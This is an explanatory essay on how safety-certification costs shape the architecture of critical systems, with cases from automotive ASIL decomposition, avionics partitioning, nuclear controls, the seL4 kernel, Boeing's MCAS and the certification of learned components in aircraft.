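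Suppose the car's checker orders an unnecessary emergency stop once every 1,000 hours, ten times as often as the performer makes a dangerous error. A fleet of 10,000 cars would make ten such stops per hour of driving. If one stop in 10,000 causes a serious rear-end crash, false alarms add 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ crashes per car per hour, as many as the checker lets through in the better case above. The developer then has to gather evidence about false alarms as well as misses.

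When stopping is always harmless, false alarms affect only the product's value. In Vaicenavicius and colleagues' example, there is no traffic behind the car, so repeated false detections can make the car useless without ever making it unsafe.

### How do standards reward the split?

Splitting a system well lowers the cost of assurance because safety standards let some parts meet a lower assurance level. *AFE 87* (2020), a study by AVSI, an aerospace research group whose members include Airbus, Boeing and the US aviation regulator, explains how this works under ARP4754A, the aviation guideline for whole systems. Developers first assign each function a development assurance level (DAL). They then assign each piece of hardware or software its own level, which can depend on the architecture. The second step allows a complex function at DAL C to work under a monitor at the stricter DAL A. *AFE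 87* also notes that developers can build the monitor and the backup to existing standards even when the function they guard is a neural network.

The car industry's equivalent is *ASIL decomposition*, in the functional safety standard ISO 26262. If two sufficiently independent elements can each meet a safety requirement alone, engineers may split the requirement's level between them. They can split ASIL D into B and B, C and A, or D and QM. QM (quality management) means ordinary good development with no special safety evidence. The D and QM split is the most attractive for a learned performer, because the network can stay at QM while the checker and its fallback carry the full requirement at ASIL D.

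Splitting an ASIL D element into two ASIL B elements saves money only if the two elements and the evidence that they are independent cost less than the single ASIL D element. Two neural networks are poor candidates because each still needs ASIL B evidence, and networks trained on similar data may make the same errors. AVSI considered voting between two or three learned components and found it unclear how developers could ensure enough independence. Even after decomposition, engineers still have to integrate and test the combined elements at ASIL D and meet the same targets for random hardware failures.

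Independence is hardest to maintain when parts share a processor. A fault in the music player could overwrite the braking software's memory or take up its processor time. Unless developers can rule this out, all the software on the processor has to meet the highest assurance level that any of it needs. *Partitioning* prevents such interference by giving each program its own memory and guaranteed time slots, which the hardware and operating system enforce.

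The saving can be large. Suppose a processor runs 100,000 lines of code, of which 5,000 are critical. At $100 a line for critical code and an assumed $20 for the rest, holding all the code to the top level costs $10 million. With partitioning, the critical code costs $0.5 million and the rest costs $1.9 million. The partitioning software itself must meet the top level. If it has 20,000 lines, it adds $2 million, which brings the total to $4.4 million. The firm can reuse the partitioning software in other products.

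### When does the saving disappear?

In the invented table of designs, the learned design cost 90 to assure at the high level, and the version with a checker cost 30. The learned part cost 10 to assure at the low level. If it stays at that level in the checked version, 20 remain for the checker, the fallback and the evidence that both are independent of the learned part. Three conditions can push the cost of these three items far above 20.

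The system may have no safe fallback. A reactor can shut down and a car can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight needs something that can fly and land it. AVSI warns that the backup must be good enough for every situation the aircraft may meet, and that this will cost money. It also observes that firms want machine learning for functions that conventional technology cannot perform, and for those there may be no conventional backup. If the fallback also had to be a learned part with high-level evidence, it could cost another 90. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (Mehmood, Bak and colleagues, 2021) proposes a version of simplex that does not require developers to prove the fallback safe in advance. It relies instead on more checks during operation, so the checker does more and needs more evidence.

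There may also be no simple way to state what "safe" means. AVSI gives the example of a network that recognises objects for an autopilot. A checker would have to recognise objects itself to tell whether the network had labelled an image correctly, and it would then be as hard to assure as the network. But if the checker has another way to measure distance, it can check that the aircraft keeps a safe distance from everything around it. Physical systems often allow such a rule because distance, speed and temperature are measurable. A rule for a chatbot is much harder to write, because the same chemical instructions may help a student or a poisoner.

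Finally, the parts may interact dangerously. Many modern aircraft have envelope protection, which stops pilots and autopilots from exceeding the aircraft's structural and aerodynamic limits. Alves and colleagues report incidents in which this protection overrode the crew and either caused the problem or prevented the pilots from recovering. AVSI raises a similar concern about several monitors reacting to one event and ordering conflicting responses. In such cases, each part may pass all its own tests. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assumed that the chance of a system failing while every module works is close to zero.

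Evidence about these hazards has to come from analysing and testing the assembled system. Knight and Leveson noted that many faults in large modular systems occur in the connections between components, faults that their own small programs could not reveal. A system with 5 parts has 10 pairs that could interact badly, and one with 20 parts has 190. Dividing a system further can therefore raise the cost of checking interactions even as each part becomes cheaper to assure.

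## How did certification change designs before machine learning?

Aircraft makers were separating critical software from the rest long before anyone proposed using neural networks in aircraft, partly because programmers work slowly at the higher assurance levels. Eurocontrol, the European air-traffic organisation, gave these rates in *Certification Cost Estimation for FCI Platform* (2009), a report on planned aircraft communications equipment. The rates are based on industry experience, and the last column converts them into working days for one programmer.

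| Assurance level | Worst effect of a failure | Lines of code per day | Days for 10,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAL A | Catastrophic | 3–12 | 833–3,333 |
| DAL B | Hazardous | 8–20 | 500–1,250 |
| DAL C | Major | 15–40 | 250–667 |
| DAL D | Minor | 25–64 | 156–400 |

On these figures, a program takes five to eight times as long at DAL A as at DAL D. Assurance probably doesn't account for the whole difference, because software that can bring down an aircraft is often harder to write. Eurocontrol's report also contains less pessimistic cost models. But even half the difference would give companies good reason to keep as much code as possible out of DAL A.

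### Shared computers and idle cores

Aircraft radios show how firms do this. Traditionally, each radio had its own box and processor, so a fault in one could not easily spread to another. In *The SANDRA Communications Concept*, Baddoo, Gillick and colleagues (2011) describe the alternative, integrated modular avionics, in which several functions share a partitioned computer. They expected VHF radio, which pilots use to talk to controllers, to need DAL C, long-range HF radio to need DAL D, and some passenger broadband to need only DAL E. If VHF and HF shared a processor without partitioning, the HF software would also have to meet DAL C. At Eurocontrol's rates, that would add 94 to 267 days of work for every 10,000 lines of HF code.

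Assurance cost explains only part of this design. Baddoo and colleagues say that sharing computers saves space, weight, power and maintenance, and makers would want those savings even if nobody required assurance evidence. Partitions also help security by keeping passengers' software away from the cockpit. Assurance cost is a further reason to pay for a partitioned operating system, even though that system is itself expensive to certify. Sharing also has a technical limit, because radio software tolerates less delay than most avionics, so fewer radios can share one processor.

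Multicore processors, which contain two or more processing units called cores, became common in personal computers in the mid-2000s, but avionics makers were much slower to use them. Aviation Today's *Safety Critical* reported that Collins Aerospace expected a helicopter cockpit display to be approved at DAL A in 2019, after three and a half years of work. According to Harold Tiedeman, a technical fellow at the firm, the display would contain the first multicore chip to gain full civil certification with all its cores running.

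Timing is harder to guarantee on a multicore chip because the cores usually share memory, so a program on one core can slow down a program on another. Suppose a control program takes 5 milliseconds when it runs alone and has to finish within 8. On a single core, engineers can reserve a time slot for it, but on two cores they also have to show that nothing running on the other core could delay it by more than 3 milliseconds. Collins had to meet a separate set of objectives for multicore chips, on top of the usual standards for software and hardware.

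A firm can avoid this work by buying a multicore chip and switching off all but one core. The firm still pays for the unused cores, so the price of the chip cannot explain the choice. A real risk of missed deadlines could explain it, but Collins expected approval, which suggests that engineers could control that risk and that the hard part was producing the evidence. Multicore processors are therefore one of the better examples of assurance costs changing a design.

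Broader claims about the industry are weaker evidence. Sozen (2017) says that most makers of civil avionics keep to time-tested tools because of strict certification constraints, but habit could also explain this. Wölfl, Siegmund and colleagues, some of them engineers at Airbus Helicopters, give a more specific example from the NH90 helicopter. They found that qualification, the legally binding approval process, caused most of the software's development effort and cost, and they gave this as their reason for proposing to generate the data-management software from models. The incentive to reduce assurance costs may also have grown over time. Aviation Week's *What Is The Certification Tipping Point?* reported that Rockwell Collins, an avionics maker, had for the first time spent more on certification than on developing its products.

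### Reactors and process plants

A reactor protection system shuts down a nuclear reactor when a measurement such as pressure crosses a limit. Many American plants kept analogue electronics for this job long after other industries had switched to computers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) did not approve a fully digital protection system for an operating plant until 2010, when it approved one for Oconee in South Carolina.

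The NRC's main concern was that identical copies of a program could all fail at once. Under a 1993 policy, a plant owner had to assess whether a shared software fault could disable a safety function. If it could, the owner had to provide a different means of performing that function. Going digital could therefore mean paying for a second system. Owners could avoid the assessment by repairing their analogue equipment instead.

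NRC staff guidance made an exception for devices so simple that engineers could test every combination of inputs and every sequence of internal states. Few devices qualify. A circuit with 40 on-off inputs and no memory has 2⁴⁰ combinations, about 1.1 trillion, which a rig running a million tests a second could cover in 13 days. With 64 inputs, the same rig would need about 585,000 years. Memory adds still more cases to test, because the circuit's response then also depends on earlier inputs.

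Some plant owners chose field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers configure for one task. The NRC approved one to close steam and feedwater valves at the Wolf Creek plant in Kansas in 2009. In a 2016 report, the International Atomic Energy Agency explained that FPGAs can work without an operating system and can run separate functions on separate circuits, which leaves less for reviewers to examine. Engineers still write the design as code and use software tools to turn it into circuits, so reviewers have to consider errors in both the code and the tools.

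The nuclear evidence is mixed because factors other than licensing also affect which designs plants use. FPGAs are also attractive because engineers can move a design to a new chip when a manufacturer stops making the old one. An owner with a working analogue system and a stock of spare parts may keep it whatever a licence costs. A 1997 study by the US National Research Council listed case-by-case licensing among eight key issues for digital controls in nuclear plants, but the other seven included technical problems such as how to assess software reliability.

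IEC 61511, a safety standard used in chemical plants and refineries and first published in 2003, gives engineers an incentive to program in a limited language. It covers systems that, for example, close a valve when two of three sensors report high pressure. Engineers can write that rule in a limited language, by connecting ready-made blocks on a diagram, and run it on a controller whose manufacturer has already had it certified. If they write it in a general-purpose language such as C, they must meet the more demanding software requirements of IEC 61508 and produce evidence that they could otherwise leave to the controller's manufacturer.

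This is a clear incentive, but it probably wasn't the original cause. Plant engineers were programming controllers with diagrams decades before 2003, partly because the diagrams resembled the relay wiring that electricians already knew. The standard gave them another reason to continue.

### A kernel designed for proof

Engineers have documented the effect of assurance cost in much more detail for seL4, a microkernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware, so a fault in it can damage any program on the machine. A microkernel keeps that part as small as possible. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (2014) describes how Klein, Andronick and colleagues built seL4, which has about 8,700 lines of C, and proved that it meets its specification.

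The proof had two main steps. The team wrote a working prototype in Haskell, a language close to mathematics, and translated it automatically into a form a proof tool could handle. They proved that this version satisfied an abstract description of the kernel. They then rewrote the prototype by hand in C and proved that the C code behaved the same way. The first step took 8 person-years and the second took 3.

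About 80% of the work in the first step went into invariants, conditions that must always hold while the kernel runs. One might be that every link in a list of waiting programs points to a real program. Invariants took so much work because the team had to show that no operation in the kernel could break them. That gave the team a strong reason to keep shared data to a minimum, and at the top level seL4 has only five arrays, two integers and four pointers.

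The team made many other choices with the proof in mind. The verified kernel runs on one core because proofs about programs that run at the same time are much harder. It responds to interrupts, which are signals from hardware, only at a few chosen points. The code that determines how memory is shared out runs outside the kernel as an ordinary program, as do all device drivers except the one for the timer. The programmers also avoided some features of C, including "goto" jumps and function pointers.

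For some of these choices, the evidence that proof caused them is almost direct. The first step of the proof led to about 500 changes in the two specifications, roughly half of which fixed no bug and only made the proof easier. In the second step, the team made 54 changes to the C code for the same reason. If the proof had taken no effort, the team would have had no reason to make these changes. It is less clear that proof caused the larger choices, because older kernels in the same family had also kept interrupts off to run faster on average, and newer ones had adopted seL4's event-based structure to save memory.

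Designing for proof used to reduce performance far more. In the 1970s, a team at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to verify a kernel and reported that the simplifications needed for verification made it ten times slower. Klein and colleagues say they gave up no average-case speed, although they may have lost some in the worst case.

Developing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years and proving it correct took 20.5, of which 9 went into tools and methods that other projects could use. The total came to $362 per line. Klein and colleagues estimated that a second kernel of this kind would take 8 person-years, or $127 per line, about twice the estimated cost of writing it without a proof. The blog post *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016) puts the cost of Pistachio, an earlier kernel without a proof, at a half to a third of seL4's.

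Conventional high-assurance development looks more expensive. An industry rule of thumb is $1,000 per line for EAL6, the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating computer security. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, calculated that a kernel of this size would cost about $8.7 million at that rate. At $362 per line, it would cost about $3.1 million.

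The two prices cover different things, however. The $362 covers development and proof but no certificate, and the seL4 project's account of certification lists five other kinds of evidence in the Common Criteria, including tests and vulnerability assessment. But the Common Criteria require formal methods only from EAL6 upwards, and only as far as the design, while the seL4 proof covers the code itself. The comparison also depends on which certified software one chooses. Aviation Today's *DO-178C* quotes a supplier's figure of around $100 per line, in some cases, for avionics software with its certification evidence, which is less than even a second seL4 would cost per line. The supplier sells software with such evidence, so it benefits if customers think producing their own is expensive.

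The proof also affects which changes the developers make later. The avionics firms in Fenn and colleagues' paper found that recertification costs depended on the size of the whole system. For seL4, the effort of re-verification depended mostly on how many invariants a change affected. One new function that grouped existing ones took a day to write and about a week to verify. Another change, which gave programs single-use permission to reply to a message, affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to verify because it broke assumptions throughout the kernel. The kernel's developers therefore talked to the verification team before adding any change to the main version. AI systems that write proofs could reduce the effort of verifying such changes.

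### The VAX kernel and the market for assurance

The cost of assurance changed what the US Department of Defense required of secure computer systems. Early proposals for its criteria called for proof that a system's design matched a formal security policy and that its code matched the design. But verification specialists on one project had managed only two to six lines of code a day, and there were probably fewer than 200 such specialists. The final version of the criteria, published in 1985 and known as the Orange Book, left out code proof. For the top grade, A1, developers only had to prove the match between design and policy, using approved proof tools.

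Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) designed a security kernel for its VAX computers to earn an A1 rating. The kernel let several operating systems share one machine while keeping their data apart. DEC conceived the project in 1981, had a research prototype running by 1984 and began full field tests with customers in late 1989. The tests went well, and the developers were confident that the kernel could earn the rating, but DEC cancelled the project before they had completed the kernel's formal specification.

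Steven Lipner, the manager responsible, said there were too few buyers and that cancelling was a better business decision than selling at a loss. US export controls on highly secure operating systems would have interfered with sales even to allies. The VAX model that the kernel ran on was near the end of its life. To save time, the developers had left out Ethernet support, and potential customers criticised the omission. The kernel was also for shared central computers, while much of the market had moved to individual workstations.

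Assurance was only one of the causes. It lengthened development, and the product became outdated over eight years, but export law and the shift to workstations would have hurt a quicker project too. The design was also large for a system meant to meet such a high standard, with almost 50,000 executable statements. *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems* (Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko, 2012) later drew lessons from the project about minimisation, among other subjects.

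Honeywell's case is a cleaner test because the firm compared two grades for the same planned product. Its SCOMP system was the first to reach A1, in 1985, but it sold fewer than 30 copies and never broke even. When Honeywell planned a version for newer hardware, its marketing staff estimated that A1 would enlarge the market by at most 5% compared with B3, the next grade down. The extra evidence was not worth its cost, so the firm dropped the formal proof work and aimed for B3.

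The Orange Book also prevented developers from earning its A1 grade with a very simple system that did one thing reliably. Each grade up to B3 demanded more security functions as well as more evidence, and A1 required the same functions as B3 with still more evidence. European governments later graded functions and evidence separately, partly because they thought complexity was what made American systems so hard to verify. The international Common Criteria largely followed the European approach.

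### When reuse is cheaper than redesign

Assurance costs can also keep an old design in use. Under US aviation rules, a maker that modifies an approved aircraft can apply to amend its existing certificate. Parts the modification does not affect can often stay under the older rules, and the maker can ask for exceptions where a newer rule would be impractical. A completely new aircraft must meet current rules throughout. Software developers can reuse approvals in a similar way. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* gives guidance on modifying software approved under earlier versions of the avionics standard, and on using processes from the previous version to write new software.

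Regulators first approved the Boeing 737 in 1967. In 2011, under pressure from the Airbus A320neo, Boeing decided to give the 737 larger engines instead of designing a new aircraft. The new engines sat higher and further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which adjusted the tail to bring the nose down.

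MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The sensor gave false readings on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. MCAS repeatedly pushed each plane's nose down, the crews lost control, and 346 people died.

According to the Indonesian transport safety committee's 2019 report on the Lion Air crash, Boeing had rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", because it assumed pilots would quickly recognise and correct it. That assumption was untested, but the resulting rating meant Boeing did not have to analyse in detail what a single failed sensor could do.

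The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published evidence of Boeing's motives in a 2020 report. According to minutes of a 2013 meeting, Boeing staff warned that emphasizing MCAS as a new function might increase the "certification and training impact", and they planned to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system. Boeing had also agreed to discount Southwest Airlines' aircraft by $1 million each if the airline's pilots needed simulator training. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and called the result catastrophic.

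These records date from the time of the decisions, so they are strong evidence that Boeing considered approval costs when it decided how to present MCAS. They are weaker evidence of why Boeing extended the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. A new aircraft would have taken longer and cost far more to design under any rules, and airlines with many 737s wanted an aircraft their pilots could already fly. Boeing was also trying to spare airlines the cost of training pilots, which is separate from the cost of producing safety evidence.

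A safer MCAS was affordable. Boeing corrected the system without replacing the aircraft, and the new version compares two sensors and activates only once per event. In 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation authorities, recommended that regulators assess every change by its effect on the whole aircraft. That would reduce the savings from reuse, because evidence about unchanged parts is of little use in predicting how they will behave with a new one.

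### Simple, verifiable and safe

A system is simple if it has few parts and few interactions between them. It is verifiable if someone can show at a reasonable cost that it meets its specification, and safe if the risk of harm in use is acceptably low. Assurance costs give designers a direct incentive only to make systems verifiable, and a system can be verifiable without being simple or safe.

Simplicity, safety and verifiability are different properties. The original MCAS flight-control function was fairly simple and met its specification, but it was unsafe. The seL4 kernel is verifiable, though far from simple. Klein and colleagues note that shrinking a kernel makes its remaining parts highly interdependent, and by 2014 they were maintaining 480,000 lines of proofs and specifications for roughly 10,000 lines of code. Two short programs on separate cores may each be simple, yet it can be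 very hard to show that they will always finish on time. A component that fails once in a billion hours is safe for almost any purpose, even if nobody can test it for long enough to confirm that rate.

Even the seL4 proof does not guarantee that a system is safe. It assumes that the hardware, the start-up code and some hand-written assembly code are correct. Klein and colleagues also stress that proving a system matches its specification does not show that it was the right system to build. When they later proved that seL4 can keep programs' secrets apart, they found many channels through which information could leak, some of which surprised people who had worked on the kernel for years. These channels were not coding errors, and a company that uses seL4 has to configure its system to close them. Otherwise, its secrets can leak even though the kernel meets its specification.

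## Has certification kept learned components out of aircraft and industrial controls?

Reliable Robotics, a Californian company, is converting Cessna Caravan cargo planes to fly themselves without machine learning on board. "We don't use AI on the airplane," its chief executive, Robert Rose, told NBAA, the US business-aviation association. He said the company used working algorithms that would meet the existing rules of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Engineers can still use machine learning on the ground to work out what the hand-written code should do. Zipline, which delivers medical supplies by drone, has a similar aim. Its airworthiness director told NBAA that fixed code modelled partly on machine learning could be at least as safe as humans.

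This is the hand-written design from the invented table, and certifying it has been slow and expensive. The FAA has approved the company's certification plan (Aviation Week, *Reliable Robotics’ Certification Plan Formally Approved By FAA*) but had not certified the system by October 2026. Dina (2026), in *Reliable Robotics raises $115M and tops $1bn for self-flying planes*, reported that Rose expected certification in 18 to 24 months, with a pilot still in the cockpit. He thought moving the pilot to a ground station was at least three years away. The company has raised more than $380 million in equity. DroneXL (2026) reported that its April 2026 funding round would pay for what Rose called a "mountain of evidence" for the FAA.

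*Autonomous Cessna Flies in New Mexico Under Federal Program* (Daleo, 2026) describes the aircraft taxiing, taking off and landing automatically under a program that allows operations before certification. Rose told NBAA that the challenge was to get from a prototype that may fail on one mission in 100 to a system that fails once in 100 million hours. The company still had to do that work without learned components, but leaving them out meant it could use methods that engineers and regulators already agreed on.

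### What do aviation regulators allow?

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, separates *learned* AI, which stays fixed in service, from *learning* AI, which keeps changing as it operates. A developer can gather evidence about a learned system before delivery, but each retrained version needs its own evidence. A learning system has no final version to test, so the evidence would have to cover how it learns. The FAA made learning systems a lower priority and expected them to remain a research topic for more than three years. For learned systems in highly critical functions, it thought regulators might agree on assurance methods in three to five years, between 2027 and 2029.

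The FAA acknowledges in the roadmap that its existing software guidance is inadequate for learned systems. For now, it agrees on criteria with each company in documents called issue papers and encourages companies to start with functions whose failure would have minor effects. It also says uncertainty about acceptable methods is a barrier to bringing products to market. A regulator has less reason than an applicant to exaggerate this problem, so the admission is good evidence that assurance is holding some products back.

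How much evidence a function needs also depends on the aircraft. The FAA suggests that DAL D may be appropriate on a small drone, even for systems that could lead to loss of control. Such systems need DAL A on an airliner. The same network could therefore be affordable to assure on a drone but impossible on an airliner.

EASA, the European regulator, classifies AI by the role people play, as it described in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). Level 1 systems assist a person, such as by suggesting a radio frequency to a pilot. Level 2 systems can make decisions or act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human involvement in real time. These levels are separate from DALs.

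EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. They set general standards for Levels 1 and 2. Public comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not yet responded to them, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the standards to particular areas of aviation. *Towards certifiable AI in aviation* (2024) gave the end of 2027 as the date for this rulemaking.

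EASA's technical guidance goes further than its proposed rules. In June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on AI, with comments due by 12 August (EASA, 2026). The draft adds Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and reward) and symbolic AI (which uses explicit rules and logic).

A joint committee run by SAE International and EUROCAE, created in 2019, is writing an industry standard for developing airborne machine learning, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In August 2025, the two bodies were aiming to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). Until regulators accept such a standard, each developer has to work out a method with them during its own project. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US government report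 on research that ended in 2024, describes uncertainty over how to certify such systems.

### Has any learned component been certified for flight?

Certification has not kept AI out of aircraft altogether. The clearest approval comes from Brazil, where the civil aviation agency announced a special condition for AI in aircraft, including neural networks, in December 2025 (Anac, 2025). A special condition sets requirements for a design that the normal rules did not anticipate. The agency issued this one when it approved an onboard system for an Embraer aircraft. The approval's relevance to other products depends on the system's assurance level, because the hardest requirements for a neural network start at DAL C.

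Daedalean, the Swiss firm that worked with EASA on assurance for neural networks, has fallen behind its schedule for certifying its PilotEye system. The system uses cameras and a neural network to warn pilots about nearby aircraft, including gliders and drones that do not broadcast their position. Future Transport News' *Behind the Scenes* reported that Daedalean's partner Avidyne applied for FAA approval in December 2021. In its published roadmap, Daedalean planned to obtain certification at DAL C in 2023, then upgrade to DAL B in 2024 for a system that would control the aircraft directly during an emergency landing.

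Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* gives a later expected date for the traffic detector, early 2025. At the 2025 Paris Airshow, Scerri interviewed Daedalean's Bas Gouverneur for *Vertical* magazine and asked how the company would certify its tools. Gouverneur replied that it had now developed a method with EASA and the FAA. Having to develop a method during the project probably caused some of the delay, but start-ups also miss deadlines for ordinary engineering and financial reasons.

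### One collision-avoidance system, built three ways

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones and air taxis, shows how the necessary evidence changes with the architecture. The FAA describes the wider ACAS X family as developed through machine learning, but the standard version uses tables computed in advance. Once a second, ACAS Xu looks up the distance, directions and speeds of the two aircraft in these tables and chooses one of five instructions: a strong or weak turn to either side, or no turn.

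The tables take up about 4 gigabytes, and few memory chips of that size are suitable for avionics. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the tables, which reduced the memory needed to about 150 megabytes. These are the 300-neuron networks used to test verification tools. Replacing the tables with networks requires new evidence, because a network can give different advice from the table it imitates.

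Engineers have also proposed a hybrid, which uses the networks wherever they demonstrably agree with the tables and the original table entries everywhere else.

| Version | What the aircraft carries | Evidence specific to this version |
|---|---|---|
| Table | The full tables | The stored tables match the approved ones, and the lookup code works |
| Networks | 45 neural networks | The training was sound, and the networks give acceptable advice in every encounter, including those between table entries |
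| Hybrid | Neural networks, a list of exceptions and a small part of the tables | The networks agree with the tables everywhere outside the list, and the software switches correctly |

To build the hybrid, the engineers divided the possible encounters into small boxes whose corners are entries in the tables. If the table lists "strong left" at some corners of a box and "weak left" at the others, the network must give one of those two answers everywhere in the box. A verification tool tries to prove that it does. If the tool can't, the box goes on a list of exceptions. During flight, a simple checker works out which box the encounter is in and uses the table instead of the network if that box is on the list.

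With the two aircraft's speeds fixed and no vertical separation, there were 304,000 boxes. The original networks left about 40,000 of them on the list. Networks the engineers trained for the hybrid left only about 170, so the aircraft would need to carry very little of the table. This is much stronger evidence than proofs of a few selected properties, such as the requirement to order a turn when another aircraft is close ahead.

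The proofs for the difficult boxes, however, took at least 48 hours of computing for each set of networks. Allowing every combination of speeds raises the number of boxes to about 37 billion. At the same rate, those would take more than 660 years on the same equipment, or 24 days on 10,000 such machines. Newer tools are faster. The engineers also argued that the speeds they had chosen usually represent the worst case, but a regulator would want evidence for that.

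In its roadmap, the FAA asks why a developer with a backup that guarantees safe performance would not use it as the main system. The hybrid's reason is that it saves memory. The engineers could prove agreement with the tables only because the authorities had already accepted the tables as a complete description of what the system should do. A network that finds runways in camera images has no such table to agree with. ACAS Xu shows what a manufacturer would have to prove to save the memory. It does not show that certification forced a learned design out, because the tables came before the networks.

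### A route for less critical functions

*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) argues that developers can already certify a neural network at DAL D without new rules. The method depends on where the network fits into the chain of documents required by DO-178C, the avionics software standard.

Developers first write high-level requirements in ordinary language, such as how often a system must detect debris on a runway. They then train a network, freeze it and treat it as the low-level requirements, the detailed description from which programmers write code. A trained network can serve this purpose because it is an exact list of additions and multiplications. Aircraft makers already use mathematical models this way under DO-331, a supplement to the standard. Finally, developers test the finished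 program against the high-level requirements, using normal and abnormal inputs.

At DAL D, the standard has no objectives for low-level requirements, so developers don't have to trace a network's weights to a purpose or review them for accuracy. They also don't have to measure how much of the code the tests exercise. The other requirements, such as planning and version control, are much the same for a network as for any other software.

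At DAL C, developers have to trace and review the low-level requirements and show that the tests cover them. Dmitriev and colleagues consider this impossible for a neural network's weights. Developers cannot avoid the problem by labelling the weights as configuration data, because they would then have to verify all the behaviour the data produce.

For a neural network under DO-178C, assurance cost jumps between DAL D and DAL C, rather than rising steadily with the level as in the simple model of the choice. DAL D takes a manageable amount of ordinary work, but DAL C has objectives that no known method can meet. Developers therefore have a strong reason to keep learned components in functions whose failure would have only minor effects. Daedalean was aiming for DAL C or higher, which helps explain why it needed a new method.

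Dmitriev and colleagues based their analysis on their reading of the standards and did not take a product through certification. They cover only networks that stay fixed in service. The low cost at DAL D does not mean the network is well understood.

### What do the industrial and rail standards say?

Engineers often cite IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial safety systems, as advising against AI. The 2010 edition's table of software design techniques lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction". It makes no recommendation for or against this technique at safety integrity level (SIL) 1 and marks it "not recommended" at SILs 2 to 4. The 2011 edition of the European rail software standard, EN 50128, marks it "not recommended" at SILs 1 to 4. EN 50716 replaced that standard in 2023.

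"Not recommended" is weaker than a ban. Under IEC 61508, developers who use such a technique should explain why and agree it with their assessor. The entry is also narrower than its name suggests, because it describes software that predicts or corrects faults in a running system using rules that engineers could derive from the specification. Such software resembles the expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s more than a neural network that recognises a person near a robot.

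The standard's general requirements are probably a bigger obstacle for neural networks than this entry. At SIL 3, for example, IEC 61508 highly recommends tracing software requirements back to the system's safety requirements and testing every branch of the code. Applying these measures to neural networks raises the same difficulties as applying DO-178C at DAL C.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, is a better guide to current AI. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I. For Class II they leave gaps, but developers can identify additional methods to fill them. For Class III, no adequate set of methods is known. The report also considers how a system uses AI, from making decisions within a safety function to having no influence on safety. It contains no requirements, so a manufacturer cannot certify a product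 against it. ISO and IEC committees have been drafting ISO/IEC TS 22440 to supply requirements.

Industrial plants usually separate control from protection, so it matters which of the two uses AI. In 2022, the Japanese control-system maker Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR let a reinforcement-learning system run part of a distillation process for 35 days. Such a controller can adjust valves to save energy while a separate conventional system remains available to shut the process down. If the controller does not increase the risk beyond what the shutdown system can handle, its developers need much less safety evidence. The standards therefore allow learned components in industrial control but make them expensive to use in safety functions.

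European law may widen that difference. The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 and applicable from January 2027, requires an outside assessment for safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving" behaviour. Manufacturers can assess many conventional safety components themselves.

### Were conventional methods simply good enough?

Learned components may be rare in these systems because engineers had little use for them. Rose made this argument as well as the one about rules, telling NBAA there was "no research problem" left to solve. Airliners have landed automatically in poor visibility for decades. In September 2026, regulators approved Garmin's emergency landing system for another aircraft (AirPro News, *EASA And FAA Certify Safety Autoland For Pilatus PC-12 PRO*, 2026). The system finds the runway using satellite navigation and stored data, so it does not need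 to recognise it in an image. Even *Certified Machine Learning-Based Avionics* (2024), which argues for neural networks in aircraft, accepts that older technology can perform most of the functions needed for full autonomy.

Driverless metros have also run without learned vision since the early 1980s. Their operators paid for fences, tunnels and platform doors to keep people off the track, so the software never had to recognise pedestrians. Assurance cost cannot explain that choice, because neural networks were not good enough at vision at the time to be an alternative.

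Machine learning could be cheaper to develop even where conventional software performs well. Slides from the FAA (2023) list ease of design as an advantage of machine learning and difficulty of verification as a disadvantage. An FAA adviser's slides in ICAO's *Taxonomy of Machine Learning and its Role in Developing AI Systems* (2025) add that machine learning can shorten development and reduce the engineering expertise needed. Some firms might therefore train a controller instead of writing one if both needed the same amount of evidence.

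The argument that conventional methods are good enough is weakest for vision. A camera can spot a glider that broadcasts nothing, but writing rules to recognise a glider in an image is as hard as writing rules to recognise a pedestrian. Reliable Robotics is instead developing its own radar to prevent collisions. Rose expects it to be certified by the end of 2027, according to Dina. Radar measures distance directly, so the system can rely more on conventional software. But radar also works at night and in cloud, when small cargo planes often fly, so the company might prefer it even if assurance cost nothing.

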